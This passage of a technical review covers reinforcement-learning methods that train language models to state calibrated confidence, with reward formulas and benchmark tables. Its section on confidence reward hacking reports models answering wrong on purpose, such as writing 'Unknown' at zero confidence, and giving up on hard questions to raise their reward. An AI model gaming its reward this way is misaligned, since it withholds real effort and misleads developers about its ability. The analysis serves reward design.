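The last form separates two incentives. The term (q − p)² is a penalty for misstating the confidence, and it vanishes only when q equals p. What remains is p², which grows with the chance of being right, so the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer. These are the two parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the numbers are:

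| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

An answer that the model has already written is either right or wrong, so p here means the chance of being right given what the model can work out, or roughly the share of similar cases in which it would be right. The theorem describes only the best possible behaviour under the reward and doesn't show that training reaches it.

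### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from their modified HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, then its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1.

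They trained a second copy with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. This copy never had to state its confidence during training, so the researchers asked for it afterwards. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to read the second copy's solutions and estimate the chance that each was right. They tested everything on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

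| | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model's answers improved, not because its self-assessment did. Its discrimination was 0.50, which is chance, and its scores matched those of a model that always states 100% confidence. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE got worse.

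RLCR improved both measures with almost no loss of accuracy. The rise in AUROC to 0.69 is the more important result, because it means the model learned more than its average accuracy. When the model answered each question several times, weighting the votes by stated confidence also gave better accuracy than a plain majority vote.

ECE averaged 0.21 on other datasets but varied widely. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions where the model was right only 12.1% of the time. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the SimpleQA error, so most of it was overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA the model was right 91.3% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.30, so most of that error must have been underconfidence. The model's confidence hadn't adjusted enough to the difficulty of each dataset. The ordinary model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA only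 because it was nearly certain of its answers and happened to be right 90.8% of the time.

Damani and colleagues also used a check that needs no answer key. If a question has only one right answer, a model's average confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. They exceeded 100% on other datasets, but by less than the ordinary model's totals did.

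The gains were smaller with other starting models. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.58. With OLMo-2, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but AUROC again reached only 0.58. RLCR reliably reduced overconfidence, but the evidence that it helps a model identify its own wrong answers is more mixed.

### The reward or the written analysis?

RLCR differs from ordinary training in that the reward includes confidence and the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues ran the RLCR model without the analysis and the ordinarily trained model with it.

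| | Tokens per answer | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, analysis left out | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, analysis added | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to reflect on its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA by only 0.03, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when it wrote no analysis. This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the reward from that of the analysis, because the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout its training and may have learned from doing so. A cleaner test would train a model on the same reward without any analysis.

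The analysis still helped small classifiers predict whether an answer was right. The researchers trained some classifiers on the RLCR model's text, with the final confidence number deleted, and others on the ordinary model's text, which had no analysis. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers trained on text with the analysis made better predictions. At 7 billion there was little difference, probably because the larger classifier could detect the weak points in the solution without the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to spell out information that a capable reader could already find in the reasoning.

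### Better analyses, and lost accuracy

RLCR's analyses of mathematics problems were often generic. One problem was to find how many different films five friends had seen, given that some had watched certain films together. The model subtracted the films all five had shared but not those shared by smaller groups, and answered 71 instead of 63. The model wrote in its analysis that the approach was reasonable, then that the problem's wording might be ambiguous.

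Damani and colleagues tried to fix this with a supervised warm-up. They first trained the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's analyses of 500 of the model's own solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

| | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
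| Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Same, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Same, with a clearer prompt | 72.5% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 49.8% | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The warm-up raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, level with the separate classifier. But accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, seven points below RLCR without the warm-up. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction to the prompt not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

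Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit learned in mathematics training, not from lost knowledge. AUROC on the other datasets also fell from 0.66 to 0.62 when the prompt changed. The earlier figure may have been higher partly because the model gave low confidence to its own misplaced numbers. A developer who looked only at calibration would have preferred the version with the broken answers.

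### How a confidence reward can pay for wrong answers

A model that always writes a nonsense answer and states 0% confidence in it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier penalty is zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards allow it in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

The weight on the Brier penalty, k, determines whether a model earns more by trying its best or by deliberately answering wrong. The reward is correct − k × (q − correct)², where correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A model that tries its best and states its true chance of being right, p, earns p − k × p(1 − p) on average. RLCR uses k = 1, which Tan and colleagues call Brier-1, and Brier-2 uses k = 2. With the Brier score alone, there is no separate reward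 for correctness, so an honest attempt earns −p(1 − p) on average. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0 under all three.

| Reward | Honest attempt, p = 0.6 | Honest attempt, p = 0.3 | Deliberately wrong at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Brier-2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Brier-1 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |

With the Brier score alone, giving up scores better than an honest attempt at any question the model isn't certain about. With Brier-2, giving up scores better only when p is below 0.5. This problem is harder to notice, because a model could keep answering easy questions and give up on hard ones without a developer seeing anything unusual in its overall accuracy.

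Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model, with each reward on four datasets. "Hard" means something different in each. In BigMath, the hard problems are the third that another model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved least often. In DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the label is based on GPT-4o's difficulty ratings. In their version of modified HotpotQA, easy questions come with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, medium questions with one and hard questions with neither. The original HotpotQA test questions are all labeled hard in that dataset, but they come with both paragraphs, so the model got most of them right.

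| Dataset and difficulty | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier alone | Brier-2 | Brier-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 0.0% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.1% |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.8% |
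| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 63.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 41.8% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| Original HotpotQA, hard | 65.7% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 65.0% |

When the Brier score was the only reward, accuracy collapsed in every test. Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse when they used it on a model that had already learned to answer well. In Tan and colleagues' runs, models sometimes exploited the reward by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

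Brier-2 produced the selective pattern on modified HotpotQA. Accuracy was lower than with the right-or-wrong reward by about a sixth on easy questions, almost half on medium ones and more than half on hard ones. On DeepMath the model gave up on even the easy problems. But on BigMath it kept almost all its accuracy, even on hard problems, where it was right less than a third of the time.

So the break-even point shows where gaming would increase the reward, but a model may not game the reward even there. One possible reason is that a model has to try the trick by chance before training can reinforce it, and it is more likely to answer "Unknown" to a question whose key paragraphs are missing than to a routine mathematics problem. Tan and colleagues leave the reason open.

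### Conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed

Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth reward never favours a deliberately wrong answer or a misstated confidence if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

1. The slopes of f and g balance, so that f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q at every q between 0 and 1.
2. This shared value is never positive.
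3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The slopes have to balance because the expected reward, p × f(q) + (1 − p) × g(q), must peak at q = p, where its slope is zero. The second condition ensures that this point is a maximum and that more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. If the shared value is always negative, the honest confidence is the only best choice. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the shared value is always zero, so the honest confidence is one of many equally good choices.

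The third condition protects accuracy. When the slopes balance, the best expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest near zero confidence, so the condition only needs to be checked there. Brier-1 just passes, since f(0) and g(0) are both 0, but Brier-2 fails because f(0) = −1 and g(0) = 0. For this family of rewards, the weight on the Brier penalty can't exceed the bonus for a right answer.

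The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, also fails, because its penalties have no upper limit. If q is the stated confidence, a right answer is penalized by −ln(q) and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q). With a bonus of 1 for a right answer, an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model saw at most five draws and had to predict the next one from five options, but could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score chose the invalid answer almost every time and had an accuracy of zero, while the RLCR model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of gaming the reward.

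Tan and colleagues fixed this by giving the logarithmic penalty a small weight (about 0.19) and keeping the lowest possible confidence slightly above zero. The model could then no longer reach the range where gaming would increase its reward, and accuracy stayed close to what it was under the right-or-wrong reward.

Tan and colleagues also connect these conditions to a quiz rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold chosen in advance. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than leaving a blank only if the chance of being right is above 75%. A stated confidence can be scored as if the model took many such quizzes with different thresholds and answered only those with a threshold below that confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that any weighted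 mix of these quizzes meets the three conditions. RLCR is the mix that weights each threshold by 2(1 − t).

Changing the weights lets a developer choose which mistake to penalize more. RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Giving every threshold the same weight penalizes overconfidence more, which might suit medical advice, for example. In most of Tan and colleagues' runs, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily produced less of it. But on DeepMath, the version with equal threshold weights reached only 33.1%, 22.6% and 29.2% accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems, far below Brier-1. This version meets all three conditions, so the cause was presumably the training process and not an incentive to answer wrongly. Developers therefore still need to check accuracy at each level of difficulty, even when a reward meets the conditions.

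### Where the reward is applied

To keep the confidence reward from changing the model's answers, a developer might apply it only to the words that come after the answer. Damani and colleagues tried this by taking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards and using the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned little more than its average accuracy. They suggest that the earlier training may have made the model a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

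They also tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This gave an AUROC of 0.61 but an ECE of 0.31. This reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half. The model may also learn to decline hard questions, and then it can't learn to solve them.

### Habits that training inherits

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already writes sometimes, and models use very few confidence values. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and they clustered near the top of the scale for wrong answers just as they did for right ones.

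They prove that the training signal for a confidence value shrinks with the probability that the model states it. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other. Stating 40% is far better, but it has an 85% chance of never appearing in a group of 16 attempts. Averaged over many groups, the push towards 40% is still about 25 times weaker than if the model had stated the two values equally often.

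This helps explain why RLCR lowered ECE in their training run without raising AUROC. The model shifted between a few frequently used confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its confidence also adjusted poorly to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, across eight mathematics benchmarks, the RLCR-trained model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 after right-or-wrong training, so RLCR did have some benefit for discrimination.

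The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, which still average 0.6 across the 50. The method then picks equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that training covers the whole confidence scale. It trains the model on the confidence from all the responses but on the reasoning from only the right ones.

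| Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other subjects: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CalibSFT | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| With CalibSFT first | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The pattern held for four other confidence rewards. CalibSFT did much worse without reinforcement learning. Its AUROC on other subjects was 0.61, below the untrained model's 0.66, so the supervised round is useful mainly as preparation. When RLCR followed, the supervised round did not reduce accuracy on other subjects as Damani and colleagues' warm-up did, perhaps because the model was imitating its own correct reasoning rather than another model's text.

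*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes the problem to having the model write its confidence as a number. In its coding experiments, stated confidences after RLCR still clustered at a few values, which right and wrong answers shared. The paper argues that no change to the reward can fix this, because the model samples a number from its own probabilities and then learns from a single score. It proposes calculating the confidence from the model in a way that training can adjust directly. That may well give better numbers, but it would no longer train the model to express its confidence in words.

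### The choice of scale

The scale used to state confidence also matters. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, without training them, to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those.

A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model. Dai and Wang measured discrimination with a score that adjusts for task difficulty and is ideally 1. The score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did more harm, because the models kept writing numbers near the top instead of spreading out over the new range. GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.69.

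Training may change which scale is best. Wang and colleagues compared four confidence formats for RLCR after CalibSFT. In mathematics, steps of 0.05, which give 21 values like the 0–20 scale, produced an AUROC of 0.861 and an ECE of 0.121. Steps of 0.01 produced an AUROC of 0.863 and a better ECE, 0.086. The coarser scale therefore loses little discrimination, but a model trained on the whole range can use finer steps to match its stated confidence more closely to its accuracy. The verbal labels "low", "medium" and "high" did worst on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.159.

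### The phrases remain ungraded

Even the verbal labels in that comparison were a final rating, stated once after the answer. RLCR scores only whether the answer is right and the confidence stated with it, apart from an equally weighted reward for using the required format. Two attempts that reach the same wrong answer and state 40% confidence both earn −0.16 before the format reward, even if one says "this is definitely the only root" halfway through and the other says "maybe I'm missing a case here".

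Training can still change such phrases, because it applies an attempt's score to every word in the attempt. If expressions of doubt tend to come before well-calibrated numbers, they will become more common. But a model can also learn to write "definitely" throughout its reasoning and then state a well-calibrated 40%, and this reward would not correct it. A calibrated final number is therefore no evidence that the phrases before it are calibrated, so those phrases need a separate test. Rewarding their calibration directly would require scoring confidence at intermediate steps of the reasoning.

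## Rewarding judgments made during the reasoning

A program can check a finished answer against a key, but there is no key for a partial solution. Suppose a model is solving a mathematics problem, and the developer has it finish ten times from the end of step 5. Eight of the continuations reach the right answer. In step 6 the model drops a minus sign, and only three of ten continuations from there succeed, because the model seldom corrects the error. To reward a comment at either point, such as "so far so good", the developer has to decide what would make the comment accurate and then build a target to score it against.

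### Targets for an unfinished solution

Developers can build a target from final answers in several ways.

| Target | How a developer gets it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations that succeed | Let the model finish several times from this point | The chance of a right answer from here, including later corrections |
| Share of immediate answers that are right | Cut the reasoning off and make the model answer on the spot, several times | What the model can already answer |
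| Success rate on the question | Count the right answers over many full attempts | How hard the question is for this model |
| Result of this attempt | Check the final answer | Whether the attempt worked out, with the same value for every step |

A reasoning step can get a different value when it is scored by continuations than when it is scored by immediate answers. For example, a model that has just set up the correct equation may reach the right answer in eight out of ten continuations, but only one time in ten if it has to answer immediately. If immediate answers are the target, a sound early step can get a low value just because the work is unfinished.

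None of these targets measures whether the latest step is correct, and neither do the sampled labels that process reward models learn from. If the model follows step 6 by writing "wait, I dropped a minus sign", the share of successful continuations may rise back to eight in ten just when the text sounds most doubtful. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point to the ambiguity that a model can express confidence that an earlier step is wrong in a remark that still signals a lower chance of solving the problem. They therefore excluded the reasoning text and trained confidence only in the final written solution.

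They also examined a critic, a network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the final reward from the text so far. In their examples, the critic's estimate fell when the text reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that had caused it. A critic's estimate can fall only in response to problems the critic detects. Sampled continuations could show the drop at step 6 itself, because a program checks them against the answer key, but sampling them takes many extra runs.

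### CALIBER: one number before the reasoning and one after

Finlay and colleagues avoid the middle of the reasoning altogether. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state a confidence before it starts to reason and another after it answers, each inside its own tags. Before reasoning, the model has seen only the question, so the target is its success rate over all attempts at that question. Afterwards it has a particular answer to judge, so the target is whether that answer is right. The reward has four equally weighted parts:

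reward = correct + format + [1 − (before − success rate)²] + [1 − (after − correct)²]

If 16 of 32 attempts succeed, the best "before" number is 50% in every attempt. The "after" number should be higher in attempts that went well and lower in those that didn't.

The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, and the models made 32 attempts at each problem. Training on the whole reward from the start didn't work because the "before" numbers soon collapsed to a handful of values. Every attempt at a question shares the same "before" target, so if the model states similar numbers each time, this part of the reward barely varies within the group and the model learns little from it. The researchers therefore trained the "before" number alone at first, for 400 of the 500 steps with the smaller model and 100 with the larger one.

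The table compares the "after" number with the results of three other rewards. In "before only", the model states a single confidence before the reasoning, and this confidence is trained on the question's success rate. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that the models did not train on.

| | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | GPQA: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 billion parameters** | | | | | |
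| Right-or-wrong reward | 78.9% | 0.50 | 0.211 | 0.50 | 0.609 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.60 | 0.149 |
| Before only | 80.1% | 0.68 | 0.070 | 0.55 | 0.387 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.81 | 0.028 | 0.59 | 0.093 |
| **30 billion parameters** | | | | | |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 83.3% | 0.53 | 0.162 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| RLCR | 82.6% | 0.81 | 0.029 | 0.62 | 0.130 |
| Before only | 82.8% | 0.51 | 0.023 | 0.57 | 0.190 |
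| CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.73 | 0.025 |

CALIBER clearly improved the smaller model's calibration and discrimination in mathematics. The larger model was already well calibrated there with RLCR, and it gained mainly on GPQA. The researchers used the mathematics test questions to choose which checkpoint to report, so GPQA is the fairer test.

The researchers swapped the two targets to test whether it matters which number is paired with which target. The smaller model's ECE in mathematics was slightly lower with the swap (0.024), but CALIBER had the lower ECE on three other datasets at both sizes. The training schedule may explain part of the gap at the larger size, because the paper describes a 400-step first stage for the swapped run, while the larger CALIBER model had only 100 steps.

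Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER transfers well to new subjects because the model learns to judge a question before working on it. The larger model's results fit this explanation poorly. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy was 5%, and its "before" confidence averaged 88% both for questions it then got right and for those it got wrong. On GPQA both averages were 89%. Its "before" confidence therefore barely tracked difficulty outside mathematics. Its "after" confidence did respond to the reasoning, falling on SimpleQA to 53% for right answers and 44% for wrong ones.

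In one published example, 196 people have flu after two rounds of infection, and the task is to find how many people each person infected per round. The smaller model set up the wrong equation, found that no whole number solved it, and guessed 14, when the correct answer was 13. Its confidence fell from 80% to 30%, and it also wrote that it wasn't certain. As with RLCR, it would have received the same reward if it had written "definitely 14" instead.

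### RL-ARC: a second number for the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, so a developer may want it to judge the reasoning separately. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask for an answer confidence and a "reasoning confidence". Despite its name, the reasoning confidence is a single tagged number for the whole solution, which the model writes after it has finished reasoning. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty:

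- if the answer is right, 0.4 × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²
- if the answer is wrong, 0.15 × (reasoning confidence)²

No part of the reward checks the reasoning, although Lee and Lee intend the penalty for right answers to allow high confidence only when the reasoning is also sound. A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes and states 100% for both numbers gets the full reward, because the answer is right and the numbers agree.

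The penalty also moves the confidence that maximizes expected reward away from the true probability. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at an answer confidence of 78% and a reasoning confidence of 71%. For an answer with a 30% chance, it is highest at 28% and 15%. The reward therefore favours understating the answer confidence slightly and the reasoning confidence more, even if the reasoning is flawless.

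Lee and Lee trained several models on the same kind of mathematics problems that Damani and colleagues used. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks and six others.

| | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other subjects: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
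| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

With Qwen3-8B, discrimination improved in both settings. With Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly changed, though ECE improved. As a control, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the Qwen2.5-7B RL-ARC model's confidences among its answers, which kept the distribution of confidences but broke their link to individual answers. In mathematics, the shuffle raised ECE only from 0.18 to 0.19, still better than RLCR's 0.22, so most of the improvement came from a change in how often the model used each confidence value. On other subjects, it raised ECE from 0.16 to 0.19, close to RLCR's 0.20, so most of the improvement depended on matching confidences to individual answers.

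Lee and Lee also had a language model judge whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. By this measure, the reasoning confidence became better calibrated, and right answers with bad reasoning became rarer. This is weak evidence that the model had learned to judge its reasoning. The judge makes mistakes, as they acknowledge, and reasoning that supports the correct answer usually ends in that answer, so the measure overlaps heavily with accuracy.

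### Ranking partial solutions

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, score intermediate points in the reasoning. They first tried an RLCR-type reward with different weights on the Brier penalty. Changing the weight traded accuracy against calibration, and no setting reliably improved both. They concluded that requiring an exact confidence value for each attempt is too strict, and that it might be enough for confidence to be higher at more solvable points than at less solvable ones.

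Their method, RLCM, works as follows:

1. The model writes a full attempt, and the training program cuts it at several points.
2. At each cut, the program closes the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately, four times. The share of right answers is the target.
3. A probe, which is a small network that reads the model's activations, estimates that share. The probe trains alongside the model, but its errors don't directly adjust the model.
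4. The program sorts the cuts into those where at least half of the immediate answers were right and those where fewer were. The margin is the probe's average reading in the first group minus its average in the second, and an empty group counts as zero.
5. The attempt earns 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 times the margin.

The model never states a confidence. It can increase the margin only by writing reasoning that makes its activations show more clearly whether it is on track. A reward based only on the margin would favor readings of 100% and 0%, however close the two groups were. The probe is trained separately on the measured shares, which ties its readings to actual success rates.

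The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, for 600 steps. On five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an accuracy of 61.8% and an ECE of 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward and given a probe afterwards. RLCR had 61.0% and 0.189, but its confidence was a number the model wrote, so that comparison mixes the effects of the reward and the probe. A more controlled test used the same probe throughout and changed only the reward.

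| Reward | OlympiadBench accuracy | ECE | AIME 2024 accuracy | ECE | AIME 2025 accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty at the end only | 56.4% | 0.200 | 49.6% | 0.224 | 36.6% | 0.317 |
| Brier penalty at each cut | 54.9% | 0.100 | 49.3% | 0.064 | 35.0% | 0.171 |
| Margin between cuts (RLCM) | 56.0% | 0.068 | 49.2% | 0.061 | 36.0% | 0.123 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from scoring intermediate points. The margin added a smaller improvement and recovered about a point of accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. RLCM's confidence was also more useful than RLCR's for choosing among several answers to the same question. Weighting votes by confidence raised RLCM's accuracy from 73.3% with a plain majority vote to 74.8%, but lowered RLCR's from 68.3% to 67.5%.

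Wang and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait", "maybe" and "I'm not sure" in reasoning on AIME 2025, although no reward had directly targeted them. Relative to length, RLCM kept roughly the original model's mix of these phrases, while the right-or-wrong reward sharply reduced self-correction. The researchers take this as a sign that RLCM improves the substance of the reasoning rather than its surface. The counts show that calibration improved without a large increase in cautious wording, but they can't show whether the remaining "maybes" appear where the reasoning is weak.

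### The closest approaches to scoring phrases

A limited search found no experiment that rewards the calibration of free phrases in the reasoning text, such as "definitely" or "maybe I'm missing a case". The two closest experiments score fixed tags instead.

Wu and colleagues had a small Qwen model divide its final solution into claims and attach a confidence to each. They had no labels for individual claims, so they combined the confidences into one number and scored it against whether the final answer was correct. Multiplying the confidences can hide overconfidence. Ten claims at 80% each give a combined 11%, which scores well when the answer is wrong, even though the model rated every claim as probably right. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to single out its weakest claim. GPT-5 then judged whether each claim was correct on a set of very hard mathematics problems.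 Measured against those judgments, the AUROC of the model's confidences was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with multiplication and 0.79 with the minimum. Training on the final answer alone can therefore teach a model something about which of its claims are wrong. The model also wrote a short explanation for each confidence, but these explanations did not affect the reward.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, put a signal inside the reasoning itself. They trained a model to write a fixed uncertainty marker whenever it was unsure of a fact. The reward depends on the final answer and on whether the marker appears:

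| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

With these values, writing the marker increases the expected reward when the chance of a right answer is below about 57%. Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. In a further test, 79.9% of the answers flagged by alarms based on the marker were wrong, compared with 52.8% of all answers. Accuracy also rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain probably came from the increase in responses with a proper answer line, from 58.9% to 99.9%.

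The reward penalizes using the marker more than twice but doesn't depend on where it appears, so a marker next to a sound step gets the same reward as one next to the mistake. Guo and colleagues found that first markers were spread throughout the responses, so the model wasn't just adding them at the end, but this doesn't establish that they mark the faulty steps.

### The same two partial solutions under each reward

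In the opening example, eight of ten continuations succeed after step 5 and three of ten after step 6. The table assumes that the model solves this question in half of its attempts, and that immediate answers succeed at the same rates as continuations. Only RLCM sets a target at either point. For the other methods, the table shows what would earn the most reward if the model finished the attempt with the same 80% or 30% chance of being right.

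| Method | With an 80% chance | With a 30% chance | What the reward scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER | 50% before reasoning, 80% after | 50% before reasoning, 30% after | Two tagged numbers |
| RL-ARC | 78% for the answer, 71% for the reasoning | 28% for the answer, 15% for the reasoning | Two tagged numbers |
| RLCM | A higher reading than after step 6 | A lower reading than after step 5 | A probe's readings |
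| Uncertainty marker | No marker | A marker anywhere in the text | A fixed marker |

Under RLCM, readings of 80% and 30% give a margin of 0.5, which adds 0.05 to the reward. Equal readings add nothing, and reversed readings subtract 0.05.

A model could earn the best score in any row while writing "this is definitely right" after step 6. As with RLCR, training may still change the model's free wording, but only as a side effect.

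### Checking that no one rewarded

Training a model to state its confidence can have large side effects on its reasoning. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to do this, using supervised training with no reward, and one began to check its work much more often. Each model made ten attempts at each GSM8K question, then learned to write the share of right answers as its confidence after its answer. The training covered only the words and tags of the confidence statement, but the same weights produce the reasoning, so the reasoning could change too.

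Before training, Llama 3.2 3B checked its work in under 1.5% of its GSM8K responses, as judged by GPT-4.1. Afterwards it did so in 20%, mostly when its stated confidence was low. Those responses were also much longer. Accuracy rose on GSM8K and on two benchmarks that the models hadn't trained on:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 68.7% | 41.2% | 65.4% |
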